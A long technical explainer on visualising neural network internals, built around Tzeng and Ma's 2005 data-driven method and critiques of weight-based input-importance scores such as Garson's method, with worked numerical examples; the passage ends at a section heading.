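# Visualising the internals of neural networks with data

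## What can be seen inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It consists of simple computing elements called units (also known as nodes or neurons) and connections that carry numbers from one unit to the next. Each connection multiplies the number it carries by another number, called its weight. A training procedure sets the weights, starting from random values and changing them little by little until the network's outputs on the examples are close to the right answers. What the network has learned is therefore stored in its weights, but a reader can learn almost nothing from a list of them about how the network gets from an input to an answer.

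Researchers have been drawing neural networks since the 1980s to try to understand how they work. One approach, data-driven visualisation, passes chosen data through a trained network and draws what happens inside. Tzeng and Ma applied it in *Opening the Black Box* (2005) to small networks that classified brain scans and email. In 2015, Li, Chen, Hovy and Jurafsky applied it to networks that process language.

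### One pass through a small network

Tzeng and Ma's networks have three layers. The input layer holds the data, one number per unit; for a medical scan, one of these numbers might be the brightness at a single point. The hidden layer does the intermediate work and the output layer gives the answer. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. A hidden unit multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and puts the sum through a transfer function, in this case the sigmoid:

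f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A sum of zero gives 0.5, a large positive sum gives nearly 1 and a large negative sum nearly 0. It also makes the hidden layer worth having, since without some such bend two layers of weighted sums would collapse into one. With I for inputs, H for hidden units, O for outputs and w for weights, the whole computation is:

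Hⱼ = f(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ Iᵢ)

Oₖ = f(Σⱼ wⱼₖ Hⱼ)

Many networks also add a constant, called the unit's bias or threshold, to each sum. Tzeng and Ma's formulas and the example below omit it.

In a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, the weights into the first hidden unit might be 2 and −1, those into the second −1 and 3, and those into the output 2 and −1. If the inputs are 1.0 and 0.5, the first hidden unit's sum is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.818. The second unit's sum is −1 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, which becomes 0.622. The output unit's sum is 2 × 0.818 − 1 × 0.622 ≈ 1.01, which becomes 0.734. If 1 stands for "spam" and 0 for "not spam", this output is closer to spam.

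During training, the procedure would compare 0.734 with the right answer and slightly adjust all six weights to shrink the difference. Back-propagation is the usual way to calculate these adjustments. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes it as a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights.

There are three kinds of number in this network that somebody could draw. The weights stay fixed once training is over. The activations, meaning the values that the units take when a particular input passes through, differ from one input to the next; the list of activations in a layer is that layer's representation of the input. Then there are the derivatives, which measure how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in one of the inputs. Here is the same network with two different inputs:

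| | Input (1.0, 0.5) | Input (0, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2, −1, −1, 3, 2, −1 | the same |
| Hidden activations | 0.818 and 0.622 | 0.269 and 0.953 |
| Output | 0.734 | 0.398 |
| Derivative for the first input | 0.163 | 0.199 |
| Derivative for the second input | −0.196 | −0.127 |

The output is more sensitive to the second input in the left-hand column and to the first input in the right-hand column. A drawing of the weights alone would look the same for both columns.

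Derivatives are only accurate close to the input at which they are calculated. Raising the first input from 1.0 to 1.1 raises the output from 0.734 to 0.749, close to the predicted increase of 0.016. By the same calculation, raising the input to 5 would raise the output to about 1.39, but a sigmoid's output can't exceed 1.

### Networks that read text

A network can only work on numbers, so a language model first replaces each word with a list of numbers called an embedding. In a toy model with two numbers per word, "good" might be (0.9, 0.1), "great" (0.8, 0.2) and "table" (−0.3, 0.7). Real embeddings are much longer. Training adjusts these numbers along with the weights, and words that occur in similar settings tend to end up with similar lists. Each position in the list is called a dimension, and a single dimension usually has no meaning that a person could name. In the models discussed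 here, a word's embedding is the same in every sentence, and the hidden layers add the context.

A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time. It keeps a list of activations, called its hidden state, and at each step it computes a new state from the current word's embedding and the previous state, using the same weights every time. After "not good", the state depends on both words, and a final layer can use it to classify the phrase as positive or negative. Because each step rewrites the state, the effect of an early word can fade before the sentence ends. A drawing of such a network also needs an extra dimension, because every unit has a series of activations, one per word.

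The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer. It has memory cells as well as a hidden state, and three gates with values between 0 and 1 control each cell. The forget gate sets how much old content stays, the input gate sets how much new content enters, and the output gate sets how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives. If a cell holds 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.1 and the proposed new content is −0.5, the cell's new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.67. The LSTM then applies the hyperbolic tangent, a curve like the sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1, which gives 0.585. With the output gate at 0.5, the activation that leaves the cell is about 0.29. The network recomputes the gates at every word, so they are also activations that one can plot.

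### Drawing the weights

The earliest pictures showed weights. In *Separating Figure from Ground with a Boltzmann Machine*, Sejnowski and Hinton used a network of on-off units to mark which parts of an image belong to an object. They showed one unit's connections by shading the other units around it instead of drawing lines, with white for excitatory connections (which push the unit on) and black for inhibitory ones (which hold it off).

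The Hinton diagram is a similar method that draws each weight as a square, with the area showing the weight's size and the colour showing its sign. Each unit usually has its own small diagram, with the weights from the inputs at the bottom and the weights to the output at the top. For the first hidden unit in the example above, the bottom row would have a white square for the weight of 2 and a black square half that area for the weight of −1. The top row would have a white square for the outgoing weight of 2.

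Hinton diagrams are compact and make it fairly easy to work out what a single unit responds to. In the *Preliminary Research* chapter of *NVIS*, a student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, Streeter (2000) reviewed the existing drawings before building a new tool, and made two complaints about Hinton diagrams. They don't show which unit connects to which, so it is hard to follow how the units work together. People also judge areas less accurately than lengths. (A weight twice as large gets a square whose sides are only 1.4 times as long.) In the function documented in the Neural Network Toolbox's *Hinton graph of weight matrix and bias vector* (2005), the default maximum is the largest weight in the matrix on display, so squares of equal size in two networks can stand for quite different weights unless the user fixes the scale.

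In 1989, Wejchert and Tesauro, two researchers at IBM, presented the bond diagram in *Neural Network Visualization*. It draws units as circles and the connections between them as triangles that start at one unit and point to the next. A triangle's length shows the size of the weight and its colour shows the sign, while a circle's area shows the unit's threshold. The triangles can also show how fast each weight is changing during training, which is different from the derivative of the output with respect to an input.

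They tested the bond diagram on small logical tasks, where the picture can be checked against a known answer. In the majority task, the output should be 1 only if more than half of the inputs are on. The trained network had positive weights of nearly equal size and one large threshold, as the task requires. With five inputs and weights of 1, for example, a threshold of 2.5 separates three active inputs from two. In a harder task, a network with two hidden units had to recognise whether a pattern of six inputs was symmetric about its middle. The diagram showed the strongest weights on the outermost pair of inputs and weaker ones on the pairs further in, though which pair had the strongest weights depended on the random starting weights. If the two inputs of a mirror pair reach a hidden unit through weights of equal size and opposite sign, they cancel whenever they match. Using different strengths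 for different pairs (say 4, 2 and 1) ensures that a mismatch in one pair can't cancel a mismatch in another.

Wejchert and Tesauro also used a trajectory diagram to watch learning as it happened. The diagram draws a hidden unit's weights as arrows along spokes from a centre, adds the arrows together, and plots the end point as training goes on. When the network learned the symmetry task, the paths of the two hidden units either matched or ran in opposite directions. When it failed, one unit usually took a normal path while the other followed a different one, because its weights had taken the wrong signs early in training. Reducing the weights to a single point loses a lot of information. With six evenly spaced spokes, for example, six equal weights and six zero weights both add up to the centre point.

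Craven and Shavlik (1992), in *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, surveyed these techniques and two others, hyperplane diagrams and response-function plots, which show how a unit divides up the possible inputs. A sigmoid unit with two inputs splits the plane of inputs along a straight line, as *Representing the Input Space at the Hidden Units* explains, and with three inputs the boundary is a plane. The first hidden unit in the example above has an activation of 0.5 wherever the second input is exactly twice the first. A hyperplane diagram draws this line, while a response-function plot gives the activation on either side of it, showing how gradual the change is. Both are easy to read with two inputs but hard to draw with twenty. In their own work, Craven and Shavlik simplified the network instead, taking its connections and starting weights from a set of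 roughly correct rules so that a person would have something to compare the picture with.

None of the academic drawings in Streeter's review showed the activations for a specific example, and he thought this made it difficult to see how a network solves a problem or fails to. EasyNN was the only software package that showed them, using small bar charts inside each unit, which take up too much room in a large network. Streeter's own tool, Nvis, drew the activation as a white disc inside each unit and the weights as coloured lines. It trained networks with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best networks in a population and breeds new ones from them, and it could also draw their family tree. Streeter, Ward and Alvarez (2001), in *NVIS*, showed the tool on networks that predicted house values and computer performance, among other tasks.

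Size was a problem for all of these tools. Wejchert and Tesauro's ordinary workstation could animate about 30 weights in real time. Streeter's early prototype drew networks of 15, 30 and 60 units in which every unit connects to every other. The number of connected pairs rises from 105 in the smallest of these networks to 1,770 in the largest.

Tzeng and Ma had a more basic objection to Nvis, which also applies to Hinton and bond diagrams. These pictures draw each weight according to its own value, but a weight's effect also depends on the weights that come after it. Suppose an input feeds hidden unit A with a weight of 10 and hidden unit B with a weight of 1, while A feeds the output with a weight of 0.01 and B feeds it with a weight of 2. No other input is active. When the input changes from 0 to 1, A's activation rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, which adds only 0.005 to the output unit's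 sum. B's activation rises from 0.5 to 0.731, which adds 0.462. The input's connection to A therefore has about a ninetieth of the effect on that sum that its connection to B has, although the drawing shows it as ten times stronger.

### Drawing the activations

Other researchers plotted only the activations, over a whole set of inputs. The simplest plot, described in *Observing Hidden Unit Activations*, shows how one hidden unit's activations are spread. Another gives each hidden unit an axis and plots every input as a point, so that inputs the network treats alike form clusters. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) points out that this only works with three hidden units or fewer, because people are bad at reading graphs in four dimensions.

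With more units, the points have to be projected onto two dimensions. *Coloring black boxes* (Duch, 2003) does this for the output units of a classifier. Each class gets one corner of a regular polygon, and each example's position depends on all the outputs together, near a corner if the network is confident and further in if it isn't. One test case was 178 Italian wines from three varieties of grape, with 13 chemical measurements for each wine. Two of the networks that Duch trained on this data made no training errors, and their plots looked similar, but the second did clearly worse on new wines. Its errors came from new examples close to a few isolated training points. Plotting the data again with a little noise added helped by showing where a small disturbance would move an example away from its corner.

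The projection can place examples with different outputs at the same point. With three classes, an example whose outputs are all 0 falls at the centre, and so does one whose outputs are all 1, even though the network has recognised none of the classes in the first and all three in the second.

Duch (2004) plotted the activity of hidden units in *Visualization of hidden node activity in neural networks*. If each activation lies between 0 and 1, the possible combinations for three units fill a cube, or a hypercube for more than three, and its corners are the patterns in which every unit is fully on or fully off. Duch projected these corners onto a flat lattice and plotted the training examples among them. Much later, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, used projections to show relationships between units as well as between examples.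 Tzeng and Ma found that Duch's plots lacked the network's connections. A plot of this kind can show that the network has separated two classes of wine, but not which of the 13 measurements it used.

By 2005, some visualisations showed a network's connections with little reference to the data, while others showed the data without the connections. Tzeng and Ma wrote that earlier work had mainly studied weights and connections, mostly without looking at the data. Nvis and Duch's work were exceptions, but even Nvis, which showed activations, drew the same lines between units whatever the input. Tzeng and Ma argued that understanding a network also means studying "how it responds to the input data that it was designed to process". They wanted a user to be able to pick a point in a brain scan and see which connections mattered for that point.

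## Showing which inputs a network uses on chosen data

Most of Tzeng and Ma's examples use an MRI scan of a head. The scan is a three-dimensional grid of small cubes, or voxels, and each voxel has a number, called its scalar value, that appears as brightness on a screen. The user marks some voxels that belong to a material, such as the brain, and some that don't. The network learns from these and then classifies every other voxel.

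The full set of inputs for one voxel is eleven numbers: its scalar value, its gradient magnitude (how sharply the brightness changes at that point), the scalar values of its six neighbours, and its x, y and z position. The picture is meant to show which of these inputs the network relies on, either for one voxel or for a set of voxels.

### Probing a single voxel

The user moves a probe over a slice of the scan and picks a voxel. The program passes that voxel's data through the network and colours the input and output circles by their values, with blue for low, yellow for middling and pink for high. The colour of the output circle shows the classification, and yellow means the classification is uncertain.

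The width of each line from an input to a hidden unit shows the importance of that connection, which Tzeng and Ma calculate by multiplying the line's weight by the weight from the hidden unit to the output. In the earlier example with hidden units A and B, the products are 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and 1 × 2 = 2, so the line to B is now twenty times as wide as the line to A. This is much closer to the real effects, which differed by a factor of about ninety. Most of the remaining gap comes from the sigmoid, which the products leave out.

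Tzeng and Ma show two probes of a classifier that separates brain from everything else. The first voxel is at the lower left of the slice, outside the brain. The output colour shows that the network rejected it, and the widest lines come from the position and the scalar value. The second voxel is inside the brain, and almost every input has wide lines except the gradient magnitude. This difference seems sensible, because a voxel in the corner of the slice can't be brain whatever its neighbours look like, while classifying one in the middle takes more information than its position and value.

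But the product of two weights doesn't include the voxel's values, so within one network the lines would have the same widths at every voxel, and only the colours would change. Either the program also adjusted the widths for the voxel's values, as Tzeng and Ma describe for sets of data, or the two pictures show different networks. Their text supports both explanations, because they introduce the second picture as "another neural network" and then write that "the trained network is the same". If there were two networks, the difference between the pictures could come from training instead of from the voxels, so the probes are weak evidence that the tool works, although they illustrate its purpose well.

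### Garson's method

For a set of voxels, the user needs one importance score per input. Tzeng and Ma adapted a method that G. David Garson published in 1991, which divides up the importance by looking at each hidden unit in turn. Write i for an input, j for a hidden unit, o for the output and w for a weight. The first step is the same product as before, the contribution of input i through hidden unit j:

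cᵢⱼₒ = wᵢⱼ × wⱼₒ

The second step turns the contributions at each hidden unit into shares, ignoring their signs. The sum in the denominator runs over all the inputs k:

rᵢⱼₒ = |cᵢⱼₒ| / Σₖ |cₖⱼₒ|

The third step adds up an input's shares over all the hidden units, and the last step scales the totals so that they add up to 1:

Sᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼₒ

RIᵢ = Sᵢ / Σₖ Sₖ

RI stands for relative importance. For the small network in the previous section, with weights of 2 and −1 into the first hidden unit, −1 and 3 into the second, and 2 and −1 into the output, the calculation goes like this:

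| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| c, through the first hidden unit | 4 | −2 |
| c, through the second hidden unit | 1 | −3 |
| r, at the first hidden unit | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| r, at the second hidden unit | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| S | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| RI | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The second input comes out slightly ahead, but the outgoing weights don't affect this result. Tzeng and Ma multiplied the two weights to account for the outgoing weight, but every contribution at the first hidden unit contains the same outgoing weight of 2, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of r.

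If the outgoing weight of the second hidden unit were −0.001 instead of −1, the output would depend almost entirely on the first hidden unit, where the first input has the larger share. But the formula would still give 0.46 and 0.54.

A biochemistry paper, *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, prints the same formula as Tzeng and Ma, then simplifies it to one with no outgoing weights. Another version calculates the shares first, then multiplies each one by the size of the outgoing weight, so that hidden units with more influence on the output count for more. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a paper on processing plant material, uses that version. On the small network above, it gives 0.53 for the first input and 0.47 for the second, which reverses the ranking. With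 the outgoing weight of −0.001, it gives 0.67 and 0.33, as it should. Both versions are called Garson's method, so readers can't tell from the name alone how a researcher treated the outgoing weights.

### Adjusting for the selected data

So far the scores depend only on the weights. Tzeng and Ma account for the data by using the average value of each input over the selected voxels. They reason that comparing the weights directly is misleading, because an input with small values needs larger weights to have the same influence as an input with large values.

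That argument implies multiplying each weight by the input's mean. If one input has a mean of 0.1 and a weight of 10, and another has a mean of 1 and a weight of 1, multiplying gives 1 for both, which is what each adds to the hidden unit's sum on average. But Tzeng and Ma write that they divide the weights by the mean, which gives 100 for the first input and 1 for the second. Division makes the distortion worse. It is also impossible when an input is 0 throughout the selected data, as a word would be if none of the chosen emails contained it.

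This may be a slip in the writing. Tzeng and Ma multiply each weight by the mean in the ordinary way when they calculate the activation of the hidden units. But anyone reproducing their pictures has to decide which operation to use, and the choice can change which inputs look important.

Multiplying has its own weaknesses. A mean measures distance from zero, and the position of zero is sometimes arbitrary. If the z coordinate runs from 0 at the bottom of the scan to 1 at the top, voxels near the top might have a mean z of 0.9. If z were measured from the top down, the same voxels would have a mean of 0.1. With its weights and biases changed to match, the network would compute exactly the same outputs, but the importance of z, before normalising, would be a ninth as large. A constant input is also a problem, because it can add a large amount to every sum without helping the network distinguish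 voxels.

Tzeng and Ma assume that the selected items are similar enough for the mean to represent them, and they display the standard deviation so that the user can check. Four voxels with values of 0, 0, 1 and 1 have the same mean as four voxels that all have a value of 0.5, but their standard deviation is 0.58 instead of 0. The standard deviation affects only the colour of the input circle, not the importance score.

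### Turning the numbers into a picture

In the picture for a set of data, the visual features have the following meanings:

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Width of a line from an input to a hidden unit | The share r at that hidden unit; lines below a threshold disappear |
| Size of an input circle | The relative importance RI |
| Colour of an input circle | The mean and standard deviation of that input in the selected data |
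| Size of a hidden circle | That unit's share of the total hidden activation |

An input can therefore be important or unimportant whatever its typical value. Separating the two is useful because a high value in the data is easy to confuse with high importance to the network.

The colours are harder to interpret because Tzeng and Ma's text and the caption to their colour table disagree. According to the text, the red component rises with the mean, the green component rises as the standard deviation falls, and the blue component stays constant. An input with a high mean and a low standard deviation would therefore have a lot of red and green, which makes yellow. But the caption gives red for that combination, and green for a low mean with a high standard deviation. Tzeng and Ma use the caption's meaning of red when they discuss their spam filter.

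The size of a hidden circle is a bigger concern because Tzeng and Ma used it to decide which hidden units to remove. To calculate it, they pass the mean of the selected data through the network and divide each hidden unit's activation by the sum of all the hidden activations. They justify this by writing that the network's output equals the sigmoid of the sum of the hidden units, which is only true if every outgoing weight is 1.

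With inputs of 1.0 and 0.5, the hidden activations in the small network are 0.818 and 0.622, so circles sized by activation would give the first unit 57% of the total and the second 43%. Multiplied by the outgoing weights of 2 and −1, the first activation adds 1.64 to the output's sum and the second subtracts 0.62, a split of 72% to 28% by size. The error can be much larger. A unit with an activation of 0.9 and an outgoing weight of 0.01 would have a large circle but contribute almost nothing. A small circle can also hide a large contribution, since a unit with an activation of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of −5 would subtract 0.5 from the sum.

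A sigmoid hidden unit whose incoming weights are all zero still has an activation of 0.5, so its circle could be as large as a working unit's even though it doesn't respond to the input.

### The head and boundary classifiers

Tzeng and Ma tried the picture on two tasks where they roughly knew the right answer. The first network separates the head from the rest of the scan. It has five inputs, apparently the scalar value, the gradient magnitude and the three coordinates. They selected all the training examples that belong to the head. The scalar value was clearly the most important input, while the gradient and the position had only minor effects. This is expected, because a head is easy to separate from its surroundings by brightness alone. Visualisation software has long done this with a simple rule that makes a voxel opaque or transparent according to its scalar value.

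The second network finds boundaries, which Tzeng and Ma define as regions with a high gradient magnitude. The gradient and the neighbours were the important inputs, and the scalar value and position contributed little. This also makes sense, because the gradient is part of the definition and the neighbours contain much the same information. A large difference between the voxels on either side of a point means the brightness is changing quickly there.

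These results are better evidence than the two probes because someone could have predicted them before looking at the picture. They also help show whether the program multiplied or divided. If the selected data for the second network were boundary voxels, their gradients were high, so dividing by the mean would have made the gradient look less important. The gradient still came out as important, so in that case either the program multiplied, or the weights on the gradient were large enough to offset the division.

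However, these are easy tests, in which a single kind of input nearly defines the answer. A crude score could pass them and still be wrong on a task where several inputs work together. The four kinds of input are also hard to compare, because there are six neighbours and three coordinates but only one scalar value and one gradient. If a network had equal weights on all eleven inputs, the neighbours as a group would have 55% of the total importance.

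### When the signs cancel

Garson's method ignores the signs of the weights. It has to do something like this, because shares that add up to 1 don't make much sense if some are negative. As Tzeng and Ma noted, the score doesn't show whether an input pushes the output up or down. Also, when two paths from the same input have opposite effects on the output, the method adds them together as if they both pushed it in the same direction.

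The connection-weight method keeps the signs. It multiplies the two weights along each path, as in Garson's first step, and simply adds up the products:

CWᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × wⱼₒ

Suppose input A feeds two hidden units with weights of 2 and −2, input B feeds both with a weight of 1, and both outgoing weights are 1. A accounts for two thirds of the absolute weight entering each hidden unit, so Garson's method gives A an importance of 0.67 and B an importance of 0.33. The connection-weight method gives A a score of 2 − 2 = 0, meaning no importance, and B a score of 1 + 1 = 2. The two methods therefore rank the inputs in opposite orders.

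If the hidden units passed on their sums without a sigmoid, the connection-weight method would be exactly right. The first unit would have a value of 2A + B and the second −2A + B. These add up to 2B, so A would have no effect on the output. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, which compares network tools with standard statistical ones, notes more generally that the coefficients of a network with linear units directly show each input's contribution.

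With sigmoid units, the effect of A depends on the value of B. When B is 0, the two hidden activations always add up to 1, because the second unit loses whatever the first gains from A, so moving A from 0 to 1 doesn't change the output. When B is 2, the same move reduces the sum from 1.76 to 1.48, which lowers the output. When B is −2, it raises the sum from 0.24 to 0.52. No single score for A, signed or unsigned, can be correct for all three values of B.

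This is exactly the situation in which a data-driven score should do better than a score from the weights alone. The table shows what happens when the selected data have an average of 0.5 for A and a fixed value for B:

| | B is always 0 | B is always 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real change in the sum when A goes from 0 to 1 | 0 | −0.28 |
| A's score by connection weights | 0 | 0 |
| A's share by Garson's method | 0.67 | 0.67 |
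| A's share with weights multiplied by the mean | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| A's share with weights divided by the mean | undefined | 0.89 |

The scores that ignore the data are the same in both columns. The scores that are multiplied by the mean change with the data, but in the wrong direction. A gets all of the importance when it has no effect, and less when it has some. The adjustment fails because it scales the weights without accounting for how the sigmoids respond. This network is deliberately awkward, and many real networks would cause less trouble, but it shows that adding the mean to a formula isn't enough to capture what a network does with the data.

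*A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* lists the weights of a network that estimates the concentration of a chemical, 2-nitrophenol, from two electrical currents, one from 2-nitrophenol itself and one from a close relative, 4-nitrophenol. At the first three hidden units in the table, every path from the 2-nitrophenol current has a positive product and every path from the 4-nitrophenol current has a negative one. Neither current's paths cancel at these units, so Garson's method causes no error there by ignoring cancellation. But it does hide the fact that a stronger 4-nitrophenol current lowers the estimate along these paths, perhaps because the network is correcting for an overlap between the two signals.

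### Testing the methods on data with known answers

Methods are hard to compare on real data because nobody knows how important each input really is. Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek faced this difficulty in 2003 when they compared eight methods on an ecological dataset. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (2004), Olden, Joy and Death avoided it by generating artificial data. They chose the numerical relationship between the inputs and the output, so they knew the true ranking of the inputs and could check how close each method came to it.

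The connection-weight method did best, with an average similarity of 0.92 between the estimated ranking and the true one. The other methods ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. It was also the only method that consistently put all the inputs in the right order, whereas the others found the first few important inputs or none. Garson's method came last, even though ecologists used it most often.

Olden and colleagues' paper came out a year before Tzeng and Ma's, and it is evidence against Garson's method, on which Tzeng and Ma based their score. Tzeng and Ma kept both features that separate Garson's method from the connection-weight method, the absolute values and the shares at each hidden unit. But Olden and colleagues didn't test the adjustment for the mean, so their figure for Garson's method doesn't directly apply to the modified version. The adjustment could improve the ranking on some data and,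 particularly if it involves division, worsen it on other data.

Olden and colleagues ranked inputs over a whole dataset, while Tzeng and Ma wanted to know which inputs matter for the part of the data that the user selects. A method can do one of these well and the other badly. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) treats them as separate questions in its simulations, checking first whether a method credits inputs correctly for a single prediction and then whether combined rankings work as a measure of overall importance. Tzeng and Ma also draw the size of each score, not only its rank, so a method could put every input in the right order and still make one circle far too large.

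The connection-weight method has limits as well. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, tried both methods on artificial data with ten inputs, x₁ to x₁₀, of which only the first five affect the output:

Y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

A network with eight hidden units, trained on 500 examples, explained 94% of the variation in held-out examples. Garson's method ranked the irrelevant x₈ above x₅, and the connection-weight method ranked the irrelevant x₁₀ above x₂. The second mistake probably has to do with the shape of the sine curve. When x₁ is close to 1, raising x₂ first increases the output and then decreases it. To produce a curve like that, a network needs some paths that raise the output and others that lower it, and these partly cancel in a signed sum. This result suggests that the figure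 of 0.92 depends on the kind of relationship in the data, although a single network doesn't overturn an average over many simulations.

Greenwell and colleagues proposed a different measure that runs the network instead of reading its weights. They set one input to the same value in every example, average the network's predictions, and repeat this for other values of that input. If the average hardly changes, they treat the input as unimportant. On the artificial data, this measure ranked the five real inputs above the five irrelevant ones. They acknowledge that it can also fail when inputs interact strongly. In the network with A and B, if B is 2 in half of the examples and −2 in the other half, the average sum that reaches the output is 1 whether A is 0 or 1, because the opposite effects cancel.

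The meaning of "true importance" is also in some doubt. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that importance has no agreed formal definition, which makes any method that measures it hard to validate. Suppose one input is a useful signal plus some interference, and a second input, called a suppressor variable, is the interference alone. The best thing a network can do is subtract the second from the first. It then depends heavily on the second input, even though that input has no statistical connection with the right answer. The second input should have a large circle if the user wants to know what the network uses, but not if the user wants to know what distinguishes brain from other tissue. Tzeng and Ma hoped that their pictures would help with both kinds of question, but one circle size can't always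 answer both.

Weight-based scores are still popular, partly because they take little computation. *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* gives the key advantage of Garson's method as working on a finished network without further training. Tzeng and Ma similarly considered methods that change one input at a time and recalculate the output to be computationally demanding. For a network with eleven inputs and a small hidden layer, that computation is no longer much of an obstacle.

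Beck's *NeuralNetTools*, a package for the statistical language R, provides Garson's method, the connection-weight method and the Lek profile, which, unlike the other two, runs the network. The package's guide on CRAN, the public archive of R software, warns against comparing connection-weight scores between different models, because their units depend on each model's own weights. The Lek profile varies one input across its range while holding all the others at a fixed level, such as their minimum or maximum, and draws a separate curve for each level. For the network with A and B, the curve for A would be flat when B is 0, falling when B is 2 and rising when B is −2.

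## Using the picture to choose inputs, remove units and find missing data

In Tzeng and Ma's examples, the user looks at a picture and then deletes hidden units, drops an input or adds training data. The effects of these changes are often easier to measure than the accuracy of the picture.

### Removing hidden units

Each hidden unit adds computing time because the network has to calculate its activation for every voxel, and a scan can have millions of voxels. After training the boundary classifier, Tzeng and Ma removed four hidden units that looked unimportant from the size of their circles. This cut the computation needed for classification by 15% and changed the result by only about 0.5%.

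The saving is roughly as expected. Every hidden unit in such a network needs the same number of multiplications, so deleting four of the 27 would cut the multiplications by about 15%.

The 0.5% is harder to interpret, because Tzeng and Ma don't explain how they measured it. It compares the smaller network's output with the larger one's, not with the right answers, so some of the changes may have been corrections. And if it is a percentage of the whole scan, the change to the boundaries could still be large. In a scan of a million voxels with 50,000 on boundaries, 0.5% is 5,000 voxels, which would be a tenth of the boundary voxels if all the changes were there.

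Circle size is also a risky guide to what to delete, because it leaves out the outgoing weights and describes only the data the user has selected. Suppose the user selects boundary voxels, and a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of −5 has an activation of 0.02 for these voxels and 0.9 for all the others. The unit's circle is tiny, and the unit subtracts only 0.1 from the output's sum for a boundary voxel. But it subtracts 4.5 for every other voxel, so without it the network might start to label ordinary tissue as boundary.

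Comparing the results before and after removing the units, as Tzeng and Ma did, would catch a mistake like this if the comparison covered the whole scan. But they don't report what happens when four other units are removed instead. Networks often have redundant units, so removing almost any four might have done little harm.

### Choosing inputs

Tzeng and Ma made a better comparison of inputs, using a brain classifier with 11 inputs and 20 hidden units. In its picture, the lines from the scalar value and the gradient magnitude fell below the threshold and disappeared, leaving only those from the neighbours and the position. They then trained networks on five different sets of inputs and plotted the mean squared error during training. This error is the average of the squared differences between the outputs and the right answers. For a brain voxel, where the right answer is 1, an output of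 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 and an output of 0.4 gives 0.36.

| Inputs | Number of inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar value, gradient | 2 | High, and no longer falling at the end |
| Scalar value, gradient, neighbours | 8 | Lower, but still relatively high |
| Neighbours, position | 9 | Similar to using everything |
| Gradient, neighbours, position | 10 | Similar to using everything |
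| All | 11 | Low |

The curves agree with the picture. Leaving out the scalar value and the gradient makes little difference to the error and removes 40 of the 220 connections between inputs and hidden units. This is good evidence, because the errors don't depend on the importance formula.

However, none of the five sets includes the position without the neighbours, so the curves don't show whether the network needs the neighbours once it has everything else. Tzeng and Ma also appear to have measured the error on the training examples. The network can reduce that error just by using position to learn where the user's marked voxels are, which doesn't help in parts of the scan the user didn't mark.

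An input that looks unimportant may still be informative. Tzeng and Ma found that the scalar value and the gradient mattered more than the neighbours when the hidden layer was small. With a larger hidden layer, the neighbours mattered more, because the network could derive the same information from them.

For example, a voxel's left neighbour might have a brightness of 40, its right neighbour 100 and its other four neighbours 70. A common way to estimate the gradient is to halve the difference between opposite neighbours. This gives 30 from left to right and 0 in the other two directions, so the gradient magnitude is 30. The average of the six neighbours is 70, a reasonable guess at the voxel's own brightness.

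The network needs enough hidden units to do this calculation. The gradient magnitude is high whether the brightness rises or falls, but a single sigmoid unit can respond to only one of these, so covering both takes two units. If d is the difference between the right and left neighbours, on a scale from −1 to 1, one unit could compute f(10d − 3) and the other f(−10d − 3). Their activations add up to 0.95 when d is 0.6 or −0.6, but only 0.09 when d is 0. Doing this in three directions takes about six units, so a network with very few hidden units is better off receiving the gradient as an input.

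A missing line therefore means that this particular network can get the information it needs from other inputs. Brightness may still help to identify brain tissue. Dropping the scalar value and the gradient and then shrinking the hidden layer to save more time would be risky, because the smaller network might need those inputs.

### Finding missing data

To look for gaps in the training data, Tzeng and Ma used parallel coordinates, a way of plotting data with many variables. Each variable has its own vertical axis, and the axes stand side by side. In their plot, each voxel is a line that crosses every axis at the voxel's value for that variable, and the last axis is the output.

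One of these plots for the brain classifier showed the training examples with their correct outputs, using red lines for brain and light blue lines for everything else. A second showed the whole scan with the network's outputs, using dark blue lines for voxels with a middling output. The dark blue lines all crossed the z axis near the top, where the first plot had no lines. The user had only marked voxels with low z values, so the network had no training examples from the other end of the scan.

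The first plot alone would have revealed the gap. The second suggests that the gap matters, since the network's outputs are ambiguous there. Tzeng and Ma suggest adding examples with high z values, but they don't report doing so. Retraining with those examples would have shown whether the tissue in that part of the head is hard to classify even with plenty of data.

This gap was easy to spot because it covered a whole stretch of one axis. A missing combination is harder to see. If the training data has dark voxels at the top of the scan and bright ones at the bottom, but no bright ones at the top, neither axis has an empty stretch. Missing combinations are common in real datasets. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) paired each class with each visual concept in CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and found that 53.9% of the pairs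 had no training examples, though some of these pairs may not exist in nature.

### Why a middling output is only a rough sign

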